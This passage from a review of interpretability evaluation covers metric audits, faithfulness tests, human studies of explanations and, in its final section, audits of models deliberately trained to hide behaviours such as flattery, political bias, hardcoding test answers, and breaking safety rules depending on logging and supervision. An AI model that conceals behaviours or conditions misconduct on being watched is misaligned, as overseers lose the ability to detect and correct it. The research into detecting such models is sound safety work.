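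Chanin also tested a real SAE by shuffling its decoder, so that each feature kept its activity but got another feature's direction. This made the SAE useless for editing or steering, yet automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing gave it practically the same scores as the intact SAE, because they never use the decoder. Its SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores collapsed.

Chanin advises people to stop using SCR and TPP, and the evidence supports this. But of the metrics he recommends instead, only reconstruction and part of RAVEL would detect a shuffled decoder, so dropping SCR and TPP leaves few tests of what features do to the model's output. The audit also slightly weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs. They did best on five of the six SAEBench metrics for concept detection and disentanglement, which include SCR and TPP, so at least one of those wins came from an unreliable metric.

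### Editing a reason into a model

Written explanations need a different kind of ground truth, because their content is ordinary language. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava created it by changing the information stored in models. For example, one copy of a model might store the claim that Rihanna is a researcher, and another the claim that she is a lawyer. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not the second.

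A good metric, applied to the first copy, should give "researcher" a higher score than "lawyer". Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs in which this happens causal diagnosticity:

D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the strictly higher score) / (all pairs)

A continuous metric that assigned scores at random would get 0.5. They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one task, the model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". After an edit that makes countertops fruit and grapes furniture, the answer is still two, but for a different reason. The results for chains of thought on two of the tasks were:

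| Metric | What the experimenter does | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
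| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

No metric was significantly better than 0.5 for every task and model. Paraphrasing was the most dependable, scoring above 0.5 in all eight measurements and significantly so in five, but never by much. The filler-token metric was the best for fact-checking on Qwen and the worst on Gemma, where it usually rated the false explanation higher. This is possibly because dots and half-finished sentences are strange input, so the metric may partly measure how a particular model reacts to strange text.

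Some of the worst results come from the way D treats ties. The counterfactual edits metric got 0.000 throughout because it only passes or fails each explanation, and D counts a pair as a failure if both explanations get the same result. The metric is uninformative here, but it isn't scoring the wrong explanation higher every time. For the same reason, when Zaman and Srivastava turned the filler-token metric into a pass-or-fail test, its score for fact-checking on Qwen dropped from 0.824 to 0.008. Their finding that continuous metrics do better is useful to anyone who has to rank explanations, but D's formula makes it almost inevitable.

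The ground truth also depends on whether the edit worked. In the main experiments, the researchers put the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. They checked the edits by testing whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but it did so less than half the time for a task about analogies between capital cities, probably because the edits contradicted very well-known facts. CC-SHAP scored 0.94 on that task with Gemma, the highest figure in the study, but if the edit failed, nobody knows which explanation was faithful.

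### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

These tests assume that a model has one correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined that assumption in a network small enough to search completely. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

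The researchers first listed every circuit in the network and ran each one with everything else removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activity on every input. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. An algorithm can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether a group of neurons carries an intermediate result such as "A or B", the researchers gave the neurons their values from a different input, made the matching change in the algorithm, and checked whether both gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that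 passed every such check, including at least one for each algorithm.

The count of 45,543 overstates how much the explanations disagree. Consider a neuron whose activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if the threshold for "on" is set between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the threshold is between 1 and 2. Both readings fit, but it is more natural to say that the neuron counts the inputs that are 1. However, the 85 circuits don't depend on the choice of threshold, and the 159 placements passed a test that involves intervening on the network.

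Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. They leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that works is enough to predict or control the network, but identifying the algorithm it runs requires stricter criteria, even when every weight can be inspected.

### From built models to trained ones

The XOR network has fewer than ten neurons, and it isn't obvious how the result changes with scale. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. When they trained a network to compute several functions at once, the number fell, at least up to four functions. A language model is far larger and does far more, so if both trends continued, its size would increase the number of readings and its range of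 functions would reduce it.

Tests on trained models suggest that the problem persists. Bayat Makou and colleagues had already found circuits in the Pythia models that were connected differently but largely interchangeable. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for alternatives by penalising a second circuit for reusing connections from the first. In GPT-2, they found two circuits for the indirect-object task that were both 100 percent accurate with everything else set to zero. Each used less than 4 percent of the model's connections, and they shared only 96 connections out of 2,351. The team objects to benchmarks such as Tracr and InterpBench because these reward a method for recovering one specified circuit and treat other working circuits as errors.

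However, two circuits that each work alone may not both be used when the model runs normally. When the researchers removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about the same as guessing between two names, even though nearly all of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. A search over tens of thousands of connections might assemble a subnetwork that does the task in a way the full model never does.

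Yavuz avoided such a search by fixing a group of 12 neurons and testing all 4,096 of its subsets. Each question had two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Setting the 12 neurons to their values from the simpler question about the main character usually made the model prefer "Simba", and often a few of the neurons were enough. In three small models, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 questions, respectively. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only modestly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line between modest and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation, but it suggests that non-uniqueness is a matter of degree in trained models.

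Tests on built models predict whether a measure will make errors on other models better than they predict how often. Pooled over the four discovery methods, the faithfulness score of Geng and colleagues misranked 8.7 percent of pairs on InterpBench's built models and 18.0 percent on the hand-analysed tasks. The tasks and circuits also differed, so training alone can't explain the gap, and for Edge-SP the error rate was higher on InterpBench. Results may not transfer even between two trained models of similar size, as those for the filler-token metric show. Sun notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models because the metrics rest on different assumptions.

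When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features in the synthetic data were active, the correlation of SCR with the direction score ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant involved only five trained SAEs, so chance may account for part of the range. Two of the six metrics could not be tested on synthetic data, because automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model.

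When a metric is tested on models built to have known workings, failures are more informative than successes. If it ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones, the metric is at fault, because the model has no hidden complexity that could explain the result. SCR, which failed in this way, also showed signs of trouble in a real model. A success shows only that the metric works when features are simple directions or when a circuit has clean boundaries, and a trained model may have neither. Large trained models with planted behaviours are closer to the systems people want explained, but their makers know only the part they planted.

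## Studies with people

Ground truth shows whether an explanation is accurate, but not whether anyone can use it. So researchers test explanations on people, usually in one of four ways.

| What people do | Example | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the explanation | Mark it as clear or confusing | Plausibility |
| Mark their own reasons | Highlight the words that make a review negative, for comparison with the model's rationale | Plausibility, as agreement with human reasons |
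| Predict the model | Guess how the model will answer a related question | Usefulness, in a form called simulatability |
| Decide with the explanation's help | Judge whether a payment is fraudulent | Usefulness |

Comparing a model's explanations with human reasons takes little human work, because people mark a dataset once and a program computes the scores, as in ERASER. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) provides three such scores. One counts a match when the model's passage and the human passage overlap by more than half, another compares the passages word by word, and the third compares the attribution numbers with the human markings. In a test of eight attribution methods on film reviews, SHAP did best on plausibility, but DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness overall and integrated gradients did best on complexity.

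People don't always like explanations with high overlap scores. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, asked crowdworkers to rate ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard. Each system answers a question and selects sentences from Wikipedia as its explanation. The overlap scores correlated poorly with the ratings, and they became less informative as developers kept competing on them.

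One of their examples suggests why. A system gave the correct area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. Its explanation included one of the two sentences people had marked. The system left out the other, which stated the area, and gave a sentence about the size of the town instead. Half the explanation matches the human one, but a reader can't use it to check the answer.

### Eight versions of one attribution method

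*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings and decisions in a single experiment. The researchers, from the University of Porto and the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, used Shapley values, which average each feature's effect on the model's score over every order in which the features can be added.

To calculate the score before a feature has been added, something has to stand in for it, and the choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose a model adds 1 point of risk for every €100 in a payment. If zero stands in for the missing amount, a payment of €300 contributes +3 points. If the average payment of €500 stands in, the same payment contributes −2. In symbols, the score with only the features S present is

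v(S) = average of f(features in S from this case, the other features drawn from p)

where f is the model and p is the source of the stand-in values. The team compared eight choices of p.

| Variant | What stands in for a missing feature | Insertion score | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zero | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | The average value | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
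| Uniform | A random value from the feature's range | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | Values from one random record | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Joint-marginal | Values from separate random records | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Conditional | Values from records similar to this case | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case that gets a different prediction | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
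| Filtered conditional | Values from records whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The insertion score, a faithfulness metric, measures how quickly the model's certainty recovers as the experimenter restores features in order of importance. The last three columns are odds ratios from the study with people. The ratios for confidence and accuracy are relative to reviews without an explanation. Those for clarity are relative to the average explanation, because people in the control condition had no explanation to rate.

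The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and risks in pregnancy. For each case, a participant saw the model's risk score and usually a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short notes such as "Age value of 70 is high". The participant chose "risk" or "no risk", reported weak, moderate or strong confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The layout stayed the same, and participants didn't know which variant they were seeing.

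The filtered conditional variant had the best insertion score and concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, so an engineer choosing by either measure would have picked it. But it was the least stable, since small changes to the input changed its attributions the most relative to the model's output. Reviewers also found it confusing. Its odds ratio of 0.68 means that if they called the average explanation clear 80 percent of the time, they would call this one clear about 73 percent of the time. The variant that people found clearest, joint-marginal, tied for the lowest insertion score.

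No variant reliably improved accuracy or saved time. The mean, conditional and counterfactual variants raised confidence substantially. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's advice.

The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Participants may have been underconfident without explanations, and a three-step scale can't show how much confidence their accuracy would justify. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For the joint-marginal variant, given the standard error, the odds ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75 percent of the time without explanations, they could be right between 71 and 84 percent of the time with them.

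The team also tested whether the automatic scores predicted clarity or confidence case by case. None was positively associated with either, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The sparsity result is weak evidence about short explanations, though, because everyone saw four bars no matter how many features had large attributions.

Participants also saw only approximate explanations. To produce explanations within milliseconds, the team trained a neural network to imitate each variant. The feature the network ranked as most important matched that of a slower reference calculation 90 percent of the time for the filtered conditional variant, but only 63 percent for the conditional variant and 53 percent for the counterfactual one. The last two raised participants' confidence the most, even though their explanations often named the wrong top feature by the variant's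 own definition.

Five of the seven authors list Feedzai as an affiliation, and other researchers can't inspect the company's fraud dataset. However, a finding that explanations don't improve decisions is poor publicity for a vendor, and the team released the review data. The more important limit is that all the data were tables of named features, such as age or income, so the results may not carry over to explanations of text or images.

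The most useful result for plausibility as a criterion is that reviewers found the filtered conditional variant confusing, yet were more confident with it than with no explanation. An explanation can therefore persuade people without being easy to follow, and a single plausibility score would not show the difference.

### Predicting what the model will do

If a person understands how a model works, they should be able to predict its answers to new questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a test for written explanations. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

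GPT-4 gave a less obvious example. It answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that bacon is pork and that people don't commonly eat pork in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country. However, it answered no when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there. The explanation is coherent and factually sound, but a reader who relied on it would predict the second answer incorrectly.

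Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each explanation, and defined

precision = share of these questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's answer

They counted only questions for which the explanation implied an answer. A separate metric, generality, measured how varied those questions were, because readers learn little from an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question. For yes-or-no questions that require several facts, human readers who had passed an entrance test judged what each explanation implied. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

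Other people rated how plausible the explanations were. Each question had four explanations, one from each combination of model and explanation method. Across those four, precision and plausibility correlated at only 0.012, or 0.021 by rank. The raters' plausibility scores correlated with one another at about 0.38, so the researchers argued that noise could not explain the result. But each precision score came from a small number of questions, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, the result does not support using plausibility as a substitute for precision. The researchers warned that training models to produce explanations people approve of might not make those explanations more useful for predicting the model's behavior.

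This design doesn't test readers without explanations, so some of the precision may come from questions they could have answered anyway. In most later studies, readers predict the model's answer before and after seeing the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design to isolate the explanation's effect.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

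normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 percent, the normalised gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two attributes. Every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answer.

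Depending on the model, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Language models made the predictions in these tests, and people may gain much less from explanations. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 percent without explanations to 63.4 percent with them, a difference of 14 answers in 700, which may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that rise may have come from seeing each question a second time.

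AI judges in the same study gained between 15 and 32 percentage points on average. The task had two possible answers, and on questions that people also answered, an AI judge matched the person's prediction only about 60 percent of the time. The AI judges could decline to answer, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

The volunteers' written comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. Volunteers predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. Other explanations contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

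The subject matter probably makes a difference too. A model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, but that doesn't help a reader predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because the answer depends on what the model believes about dollar bills. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped readers predict news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. They suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. The patient profiles that Mayne and colleagues used listed the relevant facts, while the general-knowledge questions in Hong and Roth did not, so the gap between the two results could reflect the subject matter as well as the difference between AI and human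 readers.

Mayne and colleagues call their metric a measure of faithfulness, but it tests only whether an explanation predicts behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku says that it carries the 1 when it adds, and a reader could use this explanation to predict its answers to other sums, although the model adds in a different way. The result can also depend on the reader. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from specially trained models helped weak AI readers and hurt strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

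### Deciding whether to accept an answer

People often read an explanation to decide whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied readers who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. High-school graduates judged answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 people.

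| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Rated the explanation helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | – |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7 | 46.9 | 72.4 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 56.5 |

The participants found the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it after the AI answered. They also accepted wrong answers most often with this argument and least often with arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

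Their figures don't support that conclusion. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so overall accuracy was 60.4 percent, the same as with the two-sided version. Each acceptance figure comes from about 100 judgements, so gaps of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, including the rise in accepted wrong answers from 54 to 58 percent.

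When people rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged it correctly 56 percent of the time. When they rated it unhelpful, they judged correctly 67 percent of the time. A rating of helpfulness is therefore a poor sign that an explanation has helped someone catch a mistake. Liking an explanation may not have made people less accurate, though, because the reasoning they rated unhelpful came more often with wrong answers.

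Explanations sometimes help a great deal. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how much to trust someone or something, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent. Confidence that rises with accuracy may be justified, so confidence scores are of little use without accuracy scores.

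In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turn Shapley values for forecasts of a household's electricity use into short written explanations, in a format that had scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality. The same two models then served as the readers. The explanations did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. A placebo test indicated that the presence of text, not its content, raised the readers' confidence. When the inputs were unlike the training data, the explanations seemed to make unreliable forecasts harder to spot. The experiment needs repeating with people, because AI and human readers often disagreed in Hong and Roth's study.

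### Simulating users to choose the right explanation

Testing every kind of explanation on every task with real people would be very expensive. Nofshin and colleagues therefore used a simulated user, only to decide which experiments were worth running. The simulated user was a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules, at most two levels deep. It learned each task from ten examples, about as many as a person could study in one sitting.

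The researchers computed four kinds of attribution for the same functions: the most faithful one possible, a sparse one with few non-zero numbers, a robust one that changes little between similar inputs, and one that was both sparse and robust. They chose functions for which these properties conflict. The simulated users then did three tasks. As in the loan examples, the faithful explanation was best for finding a forbidden feature, and the robust one was best for "what if" questions. For predicting the model's output, the faithful and sparse explanations were equally good, but the sparse one was better when the simulated user could consider only the two largest numbers.

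The study with people was set on a fictional planet, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. They diagnosed aliens, predicted changes in an alien's risk score, or checked whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait. The explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher", with no mention of AI, so that attitudes to AI wouldn't affect the results. Some participants had a time limit, to imitate the simulated user who could consider only two numbers.

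Of the 17 differences the simulation predicted, seven appeared among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half of each group. No result went significantly in the opposite direction. The results matched the predictions best on the forbidden-feature task, though real people did better at it than the simulated user. People tended to learn that any nonzero number meant the doctor had used the trait, while the decision tree that served as the simulated user set its threshold too high.

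The 13 is less impressive than it sounds. The groups had a median of ten people, so the better half was often only about five, and selecting people by their scores removes much of the variation that would otherwise make a difference hard to detect. Also, on many of the test questions, the simulated user had succeeded only with the explanation predicted to be best. The study shows that the right property can matter a great deal in favourable conditions, but not how much it matters in ordinary cases.

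### The dispute over plausibility

One argument for plausibility is that people have to read explanations and be willing to use them. Schuff and colleagues point out that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. Explanations are also harder to understand than researchers may assume. Nofshin and colleagues recruited 287 people, and only 156 passed a basic check that they understood the information and the explanations. More faithful numbers would probably have made no difference to the others.

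The objection is that people can find an explanation convincing even when it is false. Schuff and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a model has an explanation that is both faithful and plausible, and is then replaced with a model that reaches the same answer in a different way. The explanation is as plausible as before, but it is now false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a plausible explanation can hide this kind of unfaithfulness and make a wrong answer look right, which may lead people to rely too much on the model.

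Much of this dispute is resolved once we separate two parts of plausibility: how easy an explanation is to understand and how persuasive it is. The argument about usable explanations supports ease of understanding, while most of the evidence of harm concerns persuasiveness. Researchers can test understanding directly by asking people what an explanation implies about a new case, rather than whether they find it convincing.

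An explanation has to persuade people when the model is right if they are to benefit from its answers, but it should persuade them less when the model is wrong. A study can measure this difference only if it includes wrong answers and counts how often people accept them. Results from Palod and colleagues suggest that a popular explanation can meet this standard. People rated two-sided arguments as helpful in 72 percent of ratings, and they accepted fewer wrong answers with these arguments than in any other condition.

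## Audits of models with hidden behaviours, and which criteria each safety use needs

Palod and colleagues knew which answers were wrong, so they could count how often people accepted them. Someone who audits a new AI model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour. Researchers therefore practise on models that they have trained to misbehave in a specific way and not to disclose it. They give an investigator a tool and measure how much more often the investigator finds the behaviour with the tool than without it. These models are often called model organisms, a term borrowed from biology.

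*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Human investigators are scarce, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the exercise, so newer audits use AI agents as investigators.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some are easy to notice, such as constant flattery. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain contexts.

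The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with as many ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. The milder version of this training used evasive answers as examples, and the stricter version also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining the two ways of planting with the two ways of hiding gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

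The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one more tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs with each tool on each target model. Black-box tools use only the target model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its internal activity.

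| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | Has the model continue raw text that isn't laid out as a chat | 58.0 |
| User sampling, scaffolded | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | Has the model continue a reply that someone else began | 51.6 |
| None | – | 35.5 |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | As above, but the investigator writes each prompt | 34.5–35.0 |
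| Petri | Supplies conversations in which another AI agent has already tested the model | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | Pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers | 22.3 |

In the scaffolded versions, another language model writes a varied batch of prompts and the investigator gets all the results. Tool output didn't count towards the investigator's limit of 25,000 tokens, so some of the advantage may come from seeing many more samples.

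The ranking of the tools depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. On models that learned from documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6 percent of the time after the milder training against confession and 82.6 percent after the stricter. The format probably helped, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may produce similar text when continuing one. On models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

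White-box tools showed the same pattern. Among models with the milder training, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the document-trained models and left it at about 34 percent on the conversation-trained ones. On models with the stricter training, the tools lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

The success rate penalises missed behaviours but not wrong guesses. An investigator who makes one right guess and nine wrong ones gets a full score, although in a real audit somebody would have to follow up all ten.

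### Informative tools that don't help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by checking whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on these checks often failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When prefilling, it often started the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway.

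Some tools also distracted the investigator. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Investigators who read the Petri summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often as those without them.

The third reason is that recognising the right hypothesis is easier than thinking of it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. An SAE surfaced features for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", a good clue, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

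White-box tools did raise the success rate in some cases. On a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 run of 16 with chat alone, 8 with SAE features and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. But with two of the scaffolded black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

Scoring only the tools' output would therefore have overrated several of them. The audit score also has a weakness, because it depends on the investigator's skill as well as the tool's quality. The team concludes that the scaffolding matters as much as the underlying technique, but says this may change as agents become more capable.

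### A hidden rule that the researchers know exactly

If a model reveals its behaviour when asked the right question, a tool that examines the model's internals can get credit for information that questioning alone would have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark designed to control for it.

Each of 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B was trained to give yes-or-no answers by a hidden decision tree. Each input has ten named fields, and the tree uses between one and four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might depend on whether its actions are logged and how closely it is supervised. A third of the models learned to state the real rule when asked for a reason, a third learned to state a false rule based on other fields, and a third were not trained to explain their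 answers.

An investigator sees the model's answers to ten inputs, plus the output of at most one tool, and proposes a rule. The researchers apply the rule to 90 new inputs and count correct predictions. They proved a limit on how much a tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, D is the ten examples, V is the model's stated reason and W is the tool's output. The term I measures how much W reveals about the answer Y to a new input X beyond what the examples and the stated reason already reveal. The tool can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy if I is 0.02 nats (units of information), and nothing if the stated reason gives the whole rule. The left-hand inequality holds because the best possible predictor ignores useless output. Claude Haiku 4.5 could not always ignore it, as honesty steering showed.

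The last column of the table scores whether the investigator named the right fields, using the F1 score, for models without training in explanation.

| Added to the ten examples | Accuracy, no training in explanation (%) | Accuracy, true reasons (%) | Accuracy, false reasons (%) | Fields identified (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP, an attribution method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
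| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful and worst when they weren't. Attribution helped in every condition. SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates activity partway through the model into the words it would produce, gave no reliable benefit.

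Zhong and colleagues analysed why the tools' scores varied from field to field. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in RelP scores and 2 percent of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whatever the rule. A readout can therefore be accurate about what a model represents and still reveal little about what the model uses.

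The benchmark also scores identifying the fields a model uses separately from predicting its decisions. For trees with four fields, RelP raised the field score from 34.0 to 56.7 percent but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 percent. Knowing which fields matter isn't enough to work out every threshold and branch. The field score would matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a model checks for logging before it breaks a rule, while accuracy would matter to someone who has to predict the model's next decision.

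Using the models' internals still brought only modest gains. A simple program that used only the ten examples and the fact that the rule was a decision tree reached 77.1 percent on models without training in explanation and 78.5 percent on models that gave false reasons. It took a vote among the trees that fitted the examples. These scores are close to those of RelP, which uses the model's internals. In a real audit, however, nobody knows the form of the rule.

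### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* tests tools on behaviours that arose by themselves. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called "randomNum(max, min)" in 26 of 30 attempts, saying it returned numbers from 2 to 9 when the real range was 2 to 11. When an investigating agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently misled it.

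The researchers collected many experiments of this kind and turned them into prediction tasks. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads a conversation and estimates whether a given edit to the prompt would change a given behaviour. An edit counts as a real cause if it shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if it shifted it by 15 or less. Some predictors could also consult activation oracles, SAE features or a natural language autoencoder.

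None of the three tools improved the predictions on either target model. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another model tried overnight to improve the prompts. Each of the four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this outcome.

The tools did change the predictor's answers, but the times they misled it offset the times they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly attributed the behaviour to the cause for only 0.6 percent of the real causes.

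These results seem to contradict *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents with the same kind of tool beat the alternatives at auditing a deliberately misaligned model. The difference may lie in the models, because a planted behaviour often shows up as something out of place. For example, a model that has learned to keep a word secret may have that word active inside it during a conversation that never mentions it, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. The cause of the "randomNum" mistake was in the prompt, so nothing was out of place.

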